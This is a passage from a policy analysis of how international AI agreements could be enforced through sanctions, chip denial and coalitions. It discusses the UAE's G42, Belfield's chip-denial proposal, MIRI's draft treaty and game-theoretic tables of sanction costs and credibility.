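The United States set up Pax Silica to coordinate friendly countries' supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and software. The founding members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. CEPA, a think tank that supports cooperation between the United States and Europe, notes that Taiwan and the Netherlands joined only as guests and that Germany was absent. Without them, the members cannot coordinate the manufacture of leading-edge chips or the machines that make them. CEPA also criticizes the group's commitments as vague.

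In the summer of 2026, Pax Silica invited bids for grants of $1 million to $50 million to build a system that verifies the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment, according to fundsforNGOs' *CFPs* (2026). Such a system could help inspectors trace processors under an AI agreement, but it would not produce any metal or chips. Individual governments made the deals that have increased supply, such as those with Lynas and MP Materials. Japan made its first deal with Lynas more than a decade before Pax Silica began.

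### Whether to use leverage or save it

A state that uses its leverage gives buyers a reason to depend on it less. In February 2025, two months before China imposed the rare earth licensing that closed car factories, the Carnegie Endowment argued that the country's earlier mineral bans had already started a process that could weaken China's position. American controls had the same problem, and delay made it worse. The US government revealed its intentions early but closed gaps in the controls slowly, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

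Suppose a state's leverage is worth 100 today and shrinks by 5% a year while unused, but by 20% a year once the state has used it. After five years, the state would have 77 left if it had waited and 33 if it had used its leverage at the start. A government that expected a more important dispute within those five years, perhaps over AI, would have good reason to wait.

But if buyers are already building new refineries as fast as they can, the leverage shrinks by 20% a year whatever the state does, so the state gains nothing by waiting. The United States and China have both moved toward this situation since 2025. Each has shown the other what it can withhold, and each is spending money to depend less on the other. Both are therefore more tempted to use their leverage soon, even in a dispute over tariffs.

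A short, limited cutoff is a compromise. It reminds buyers of their dependence, and when shipments resume, cheap supplies make new plants less profitable. China's licensing in 2025 worked roughly this way. CSIS thinks the restrictions backfired, because they led so many governments to work together to find other suppliers. But so far China has lost little of its market, and the restrictions helped it win a truce. The price guarantees could prove CSIS right, because they keep new plants open after Chinese exports resume.

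### Leverage and the pace of AI

A violation of an AI agreement would happen much faster than any of this construction, since a large training run may take only months. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive within the next three years, Natalucci and Rebucci's estimates imply that neither country will have ended its main dependence on the other by then.

That gives a coalition enough time to threaten China with a loss of chips and machines, but it also leaves China able to retaliate. The coalition could not wait for its own refineries to open before confronting a violator. A stockpile is the only defense it could have ready soon against a mineral cutoff, and it would be cheap at the IEA's estimated cost.

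Leverage that lasts for years can still work too slowly. In the example above, a company that lost its supply of new machines was only 17% short after the first year. A government that wanted to finish one training run on chips it already owned could ignore that shortfall. The threat of a cutoff would work better on a government that expected to need several more generations of chips to stay competitive than on one that thought the first model would decide the contest or help its engineers design the missing machines.

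Slower AI progress would create the opposite problem. An agreement that had to last until 2040 would outlive many of today's chokepoints, so a penalty that seemed severe at signing might do little harm by the time someone cheated. A surprise breakthrough of the kind Natalucci and Rebucci warn about could end a dependence even sooner. A long agreement would therefore need regular reviews with the power to replace a ban on one input once the target could make its own.

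## Data-center hosts and peripheral AI states as targets

Europe hesitates to penalize the United States, and Washington has spared China several penalties. A skeptic could conclude that sanctions over AI would work only against peripheral states, which buy or host AI inputs but control no irreplaceable ones. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are good tests of that claim because they host or plan to host large data centers and need foreign chips to fill them.

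### What a host controls

The largest planned site is in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus with a first stage of one gigawatt. So far, a subsidiary of G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has finished only two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. If an Nvidia H100 processor uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 200 megawatts could run roughly 140,000 of them.

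In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than six gigawatts of data-center capacity. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Saudi and Emirati companies continued their plans despite the American war with Iran, but that the projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI. Some of the chip demand in Southeast Asia probably comes from China. Chip orders to the region surged in the year to June 2026, and many Chinese firms have subsidiaries there, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026).

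The company that builds a data center often doesn't run the chips inside it. For example, G42's subsidiary Khazna is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE. Washington can require a license for new chips, replacements for failed ones, and related software, regardless of who owns the chips.

A data-center host controls land, electricity and permits, which are valuable but also available in other countries. If the UAE closed its campus, the customers would lose money and time but could then build somewhere else. Taiwan's chip factories would be harder to replace, because nobody could supply the same chips from anywhere else for years.

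### Leverage from outside the supply chain

Sanctioning a host can still hurt the sanctioning state for reasons that have little to do with chips. The UAE has abundant energy and money, and it builds quickly. Its investment fund MGX was one of the first four shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for American data centers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule relaxing American export controls, puts the country's investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. It also credits the UAE with a "key role" in supporting American interests during the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

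In the game from the section on threats, the sender was willing to sanction a data-center host because it would gain 60 and lose only 5. If losing Emirati money and military help raised that loss to 65, the sender would back down, even though the UAE controls no chokepoint.

A host could also seize the equipment on its soil. A government that seized 100,000 processors would have enough for a large training run, and an export ban would not recover them. The owner could refuse to maintain the software, and Washington could block spare parts, but many of the chips might work for years. The government could probably seize chips only once, since foreign companies would stop sending them. A threat to withhold chips therefore works best before a host has filled its data centers.

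### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs G42. The company used to invest in Chinese technology firms and had Huawei equipment in its data centers. American security officials openly criticized these ties. In October 2023 the United States began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for parts of the Middle East, according to ThePrint. This meant G42 could no longer count on getting Nvidia's processors.

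G42 changed course within weeks. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that the company gave up its stakes in the Chinese firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor that November. In December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." G42 also scrapped Chinese hardware that one of its representatives valued at $1.7–2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched G42 remove Huawei equipment.

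In return, the US government assured G42 of continued access to American technology, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*. Microsoft announced its investment in April 2024 after consulting both governments, and a White House official later said Washington liked the deal because it pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024). Late that year, Washington reportedly licensed H100 exports to a Microsoft-run data center in the UAE.

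The terms have since become much more generous. Since July 2026, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the Emirati government have been able to buy advanced chips without a license. So have American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). But G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. Other Emirati companies still need licenses or approval.

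### A penalty or a purchase?

By the definition in the first section, the licensing rule was an export control and not a sanction, because Washington did not impose it to punish G42 for breaking a promise. It still threatened G42 with the loss of Nvidia's chips if it kept its Chinese suppliers. The licenses and Microsoft's money were the reward in the bargain. Washington had created the shortage that gave G42 a reason to negotiate, and easing that shortage was part of the reward.

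The $1.5 billion that came in can't be set directly against the $1.7–2 billion of hardware that went out, because Microsoft's money was an investment and the old hardware was worth less than it had cost. Access to American chips was probably worth far more to G42 than either the investment or the old hardware, since G42 wanted 10 to 100 times the data-center capacity in its agreement with Microsoft.

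The UAE gave up less than G42's statements suggest. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state-owned telecom company e& still works with Huawei. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023, and Emirati officials wanted it to remain so. CSIS finds it odd that Beijing never publicly complained about the discarded hardware, and suggests that the two governments may have had a quiet understanding.

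The G42 case is good evidence that a peripheral state will change suppliers when the threat is real, the reward is large and its other main partner does not retaliate. Asking a state to give up a frontier AI program would be a bigger demand. A foreign official told CSIS that several Emirati leaders are "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any intellectual task. Leaders who expect that much from AI might accept heavy losses to keep a program going, although they would still need someone to sell them the chips.

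### Denying chips to states outside an agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making chip supply conditional on following safety rules. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members from exporting nuclear material to states that lack approved safeguards. An international AI agency would set rules for frontier training and check whether each country followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed the check. A country that later complied could buy again.

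If a government refused to let inspectors into a new data center, the country would be marked as non-compliant and Nvidia could not ship its order. The agreement would need only a few members to begin, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main stages of chip production. Belfield thinks Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply the first registry of who owns which chips. Auditors would later check the registry at random, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any missing chip.

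This would cost the members little while chips are scarce, since Nvidia could sell the refused chips to another buyer. Belfield argues that the harm to the target would also grow each year, because newer chips soon outperform any stockpile. But like other chip cutoffs, it would not stop the country from using processors it already had.

Belfield expects chip denial to cause some resentment because it would divide states much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides those that may have nuclear weapons from those that may not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might object. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, which would leave China as a possible supplier for excluded countries.

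### How chips and computing get through

Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered chip smuggling small. American prosecutors have since described larger schemes. In December 2025 they announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The smugglers allegedly named false customers in the United States, Taiwan and Thailand, put a made-up brand on the chips and declared them as "adapters".

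At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. That is roughly the number at one site in the kind of distributed training run that Scher and Thiergart think a violator would use to avoid detection. Not all the chips reached China, but this was only one network, and there may be others that prosecutors haven't found.

Other defendants allegedly ordered chips through a Florida company, Janford Realtor, using fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. A California company set up 20 days after the licensing rules began allegedly sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia. The governments of those countries may not have known. Penalizing Malaysia for such a case would punish a state that the smugglers had deceived, though it might also persuade the state to inspect shipments more carefully.

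Belfield suggests building defenses into the chips. An inspector could send a chip a coded question and time the answer, which would arrive late if the chip were in the wrong country. Chips could also require a regularly renewed digital permit to run at full speed. That would weaken a host's threat to seize equipment, because seized chips would slow down or stop when their permits expired.

A country that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them abroad. The American rule of November 2026 counts linked data centers together, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among connected sites. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any provider reaching the limit, although connecting all the sites for one training run might make them "linked" under the rule.

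Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The threat is to withhold future chips, so a provider that doesn't expect to need more has less reason to comply.

The rule also restricts host countries directly by requiring exporters to get licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-headquartered companies are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license rules or blacklisting. This is probably the closest current American policy to a threat of sanctions against hosts, and it is too new to have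 a track record.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. G42's chief executive called the most advanced open models "essential" when his company joined an alliance that Nvidia had started to promote them (Combs 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A state that lost access to new chips would lose less if it could still run a strong model on its old ones. Chip denial would still limit larger training runs, the violation that most proposed treaties are meant to prevent, because downloading a model does not provide the computing power for them.

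### The guidance of May 31, 2026

Even the United States has struggled to deny chips consistently. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department clarified that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. This had been unclear since May 2025, when the department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the Biden administration.

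FDD, a think tank that wants tighter controls, calls the guidance an admission of failure and infers that American firms sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries during the gap, though it does not know how many. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reads the guidance more mildly, as confirming a 2023 requirement that the rollback had left ambiguous. They differ on how much blame Commerce deserves, but both describe a rule that exporters could doubt for about a year, which is long enough for a large training run.

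Firms that had bought chips without the required license could keep using them until further notice. FDD wants Commerce to revoke that permission. An equally lenient AI agreement would stop a violator from expanding but let it finish any training run it had already started.

The head of the agency responsible for export controls has said that enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Congress raised the agency's budget by 23% for 2026, but the November rule gave it much more to check, including who rents computing power in countries where it may have few inspectors.

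### Why sanction a host at all?

One objection to sanctioning states such as the UAE or Malaysia is that they are unlikely to commit the most dangerous violations, so success against them would show little about how to stop a forbidden training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

The Gulf's share of the world's computing power could grow, however. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would need about five gigawatts, the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the UAE finishes the campus, that site alone could have enough power for such a run, though the model's developer might well be American or Chinese. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics already worry that G42 will rent its computing power to China.

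A central state may also back a host. China could sell Huawei's processors to a country that lost access to Nvidia's, or restrict mineral exports to the coalition in support of that country. For now, China has few advanced chips to spare. FDD cites reports that China's military was still trying to buy Nvidia's processors even as it used more of Huawei's. The United States could protect a client much more effectively. If an American company carried out a forbidden run in Abu Dhabi with Washington's approval, other countries could threaten the UAE, but they would have to confront the United States to stop the supply of chips.

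Pressure on hosts is more useful when a central state wants to move work abroad because it cannot do it at home. Chinese developers such as Moonshot already do this because they lack chips. Under an AI agreement, a coalition could threaten to stop selling chips to Malaysia or the UAE if they let a violator rent their data centers. Both have far more to gain from future chips than from one customer, so they would probably comply. The violator would then have to use processors at home. This would slow China considerably but barely affect the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power on its own soil.

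## Collective and narrow sanctions as a way to make the threat believable

Sanctions on a data-center host usually cost the sender little, so the host has good reason to believe the threat. The skeptic argues that sanctions on China or the United States would cost the sender far too much for the threat to be believable. The two main ways to reduce that cost are to share it among many states and to withhold only a few goods, such as AI chips.

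### A coalition of middle powers

A 2025 proposal calls on middle powers to form a coalition, without waiting for Washington or Beijing, to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. According to the proposal, most middle powers otherwise have to side with a superpower and hope it will respect their sovereignty once it has the technology. The proposal calls this the "Vassal's Wager".

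The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The first few members would therefore not have to confront a superpower before the group had much leverage. Rich countries could not meet the population test alone. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India together would narrowly pass both tests.

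Members of the coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also agree on red lines for dangerous AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. They would impose each penalty jointly, so that any retaliation fell on all of them. The drafters hope that states would lose more by staying outside as the coalition grew, until one superpower joined to hold back the other.

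The entry test measures economic output and population, but not control of chokepoints. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML, but ASML depends on American parts and licenses. Without Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, the coalition could do little to interrupt the supply of chips to American developers.

Critics have raised two main objections. One is that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. In the game from the section on threats, the violator's gain (G) would then exceed any harm (H) that sanctions could do. A drafter called this objection reasonable and said the proposal includes self-defense because of it. Even if sanctions did not make the superpowers give up, the drafter argued, they might slow the superpowers' AI programs and give middle powers time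 to prepare a military deterrent.

The other objection is that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. The drafter admitted that the first version of the proposal did not address this and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would hold only if its members were deeply convinced of the danger.

### Why members might leave

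In the original game, a lone sender would pay 80 to sanction the central state and expect a benefit of only 30, so it backed down. Suppose five equal members share the cost, and each values ending the violation at 100, as the lone sender did. Each pays 16 for the same expected benefit of 30, so each expects to gain 14 by acting.

However, a member could do slightly better by dropping out while the others carried on. If its exit cut the chance of success from 20% to 16%, the member would still expect a benefit of 16 from the others' sanctions and would pay nothing. A penalty of just over 2 for leaving would be enough to keep it in.

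The target can make leaving much more attractive. If it threatened one member with an extra loss of 20, the penalty for leaving would have to exceed 22. If all five members shared that loss, each would lose 4, and a penalty of just over 6 would be enough. Members that impose sanctions together would therefore also need a way to compensate whoever suffered most, much as oil importers agreed in 1974 to share their supplies. Otherwise the target could still choose whom to punish, as China did when it restricted exports to Japan in 2026, and that member would bear the whole loss.

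A member that controls a chokepoint has more reason to stay. If its exit would cut the chance of success to 5%, it would expect only 5 from leaving, compared with 14 from staying. But the target would put the most pressure on that member.

Middle powers' dependence on American AI gives Washington another way to split them. Its June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models came less than two weeks after the company had extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Washington could offer such access to whichever country left a coalition first. Gideon Rachman expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to worsen an already dangerous dependence (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026). Brookings is more hopeful about joint action, but its goal is to preserve middle powers' freedom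 to choose their technology, which is much easier than stopping a superpower's AI program.

Some middle powers may also prefer to use their chokepoints to secure access to frontier AI. Forethought, a research group, proposes that they help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access, and threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses. Winter-Levy also suggests that some countries use a position in the supply chain to secure access. South Korea could not easily promise memory chips in exchange for American models while threatening to withhold the same chips to stop those models from being built.

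### A coalition led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, thinks a ban on superintelligence needs both the United States and China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computation used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. An Executive Council, initially just the two countries, would oversee the agreement.

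Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to any state outside the agreement. Because refusal is the default, no government would have to choose a costly penalty in the middle of a dispute. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from nonmembers, give members access to shared computing clusters, and help them pay for monitoring. If China were a member, an excluded country could not simply buy from Huawei.

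The draft would be much harder to enforce against one of its two leaders. Suppose Beijing suspected a forbidden training run in Texas. Washington would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint, and the draft allows five days for clarification. Beijing could then request a surprise inspection, but Washington could block it because the Council can approve one only by consensus. Washington could also block a Council call for sanctions.

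Beijing could still act alone. The draft allows a member with credible evidence to use "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as economic sanctions. Members promise not to retaliate against justified Protective Actions, but the promise does not clearly cover sanctions. Extending it to sanctions would help in theory, but a government that had already broken the training limit might break this promise too.

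A state could also withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and it had far less economic power than either of the Council's two members.

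### Would states that understood the danger need sanctions?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an agreement might need little enforcement. They think a race to superintelligence could lead to war, loss of control of the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected a rival to do so.

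In an illustrative game, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

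The conclusion depends on how much a government values winning. Suppose it thinks it can control superintelligence and would get 12 from racing alone, compared with 10 if both states held back. It would be tempted to cheat even if it were certain the other state was holding back, but an expected penalty of just over 2 would remove that temptation. If it expected to get 50 from racing alone, the penalty would have to exceed 40. Sanctions are therefore most useful against a government that takes the danger seriously but still sees some advantage in cheating.

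MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more pessimistic, predicting that some powerful governments or companies will want superintelligence so badly that no threat could deter them. A coalition would then have to make superintelligence impossible to build, by controlling chips and shutting down forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Until both are, Katzke and Futerman's argument gives little reason to leave penalties out of an agreement.

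### Sanctions on a few goods

A sender acting alone can also reduce its costs by imposing a narrower sanction. It could withhold AI chips, stop servicing chipmaking machines, ban the violator's AI services, or blacklist the company that did the training run. For example, such a sanction might cost the sender 10 and do the target 40 in harm instead of 150, with a 10% chance of ending the violation instead of 20%.

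The table compares the original sanction with the shared and narrow versions, using the same rules as the original game.

| | Broad, one sender | Broad, five senders | Narrow, limited retaliation | Narrow, broad retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each sender of ending the violation (V) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that sanctions end it (p) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of a kept reputation (R) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
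| Benefit to each sender (pV + R) | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost to each sender (C) | 80 | 16 | 10 | 70 |
| Sender's choice if defied | Back down | Impose, if all five stay | Impose | Back down |
| Harm to the target (H) | 150 | 150 | 40 | 40 |
| Target's gain from the violation (G) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Target's choice | Defy | Comply | Defy | Defy |

When senders share the burden, each loses less but the target loses just as much, so the threat becomes believable and still hurts enough to deter. Narrowing the sanction also reduces the harm to the target, which makes the sanction less likely to succeed. If retaliation is limited, the target believes the threat but defies it anyway, because it gains more from the violation than it would lose from the sanction. The same sanction could deter a smaller breach, such as turning away inspectors, if the target gained less than 40 from the breach.

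A penalty that stopped the training run directly would avoid this problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in their large chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's clusters. The violator would lose the model, and the sender would not need an embargo. But a violator could use hidden chips that had no switch. They cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

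### When narrow measures draw a broad response

The table's last column shows the case where the target answers a narrow sanction with a broad one, such as cutting off minerals, which raises the sender's cost from 10 to 70. With these numbers, the sender would impose the narrow sanction only if it thought the chance of such a response was below one in six.

China has responded broadly to several narrow measures, including the Affiliates Rule and the Dutch intervention at Nexperia. *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft* (Friedlander, 2026) reports that American limits on chip sales also ended in a bargain, with President Trump allowing some sales to China in return for rare earths.

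The American rule of November 2026 on remote use of chips is a counterexample so far, because China has not resumed its ban on mineral exports to the United States. Measures that provoke no response also get less attention, so the risk is probably lower than the known cases suggest. Even so, a government considering a narrow sanction on China could hardly assume that the chance of broad retaliation was below one in six.

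For now, a sender has to consider that even a modest sanction could lead to mineral shortages. Friedlander thinks China could use its mineral threat only once, because buyers are now rushing to find other suppliers. But new refineries will take years to build, and China restricted exports to Japan again in 2026.

American experience also suggests that a narrow sanction can fail when the target has leverage elsewhere. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) reviews 20 cases of American economic pressure, from the embargo on Cuba to recent tariffs, and rates five as successes, six as mixed and nine as failures. She concludes that the overall balance of economic power matters more than any single chokepoint, and that the sanctioning state needs cooperation from other countries that can supply the same goods, including rivals. Her totals combine embargoes, export controls and tariffs,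 so they do not show whether narrow measures work better than broad ones.

### Escalating in steps

A coalition could begin with a narrow sanction and threaten a broad one if the violation continued. The target would then expect the narrow sanction and have to judge how likely the broad one was. In the example, the target would lose 40 under the narrow sanction and another 110 if the coalition moved to the broad one. Since the violation is worth 50 to the target, it would comply if it thought the chance of escalation was greater than one in eleven. If the coalition threatened only the broad sanction, the target would comply only if it thought the chance of that sanction was greater than one in three.

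Escalation also gives the target time to prepare. If the target stockpiled enough chips and spare parts to halve the harm from the second step, the chance of escalation would have to be about one in five. A training run might also finish before the second step. The coalition would therefore need to set short deadlines in advance and agree that the next penalty would start automatically unless members voted to stop it.

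Each step must also be reversible, or the target has no reason to concede. Kilcrease rates reversibility highest in cases where the United States explicitly negotiated relief in return for a change in the target's behavior. But a violator that had finished training a forbidden model could not prove that it had deleted every copy. A coalition would do better to offer relief for something inspectors could check, such as handing over the chips used for the training run or opening the data center to permanent monitoring.
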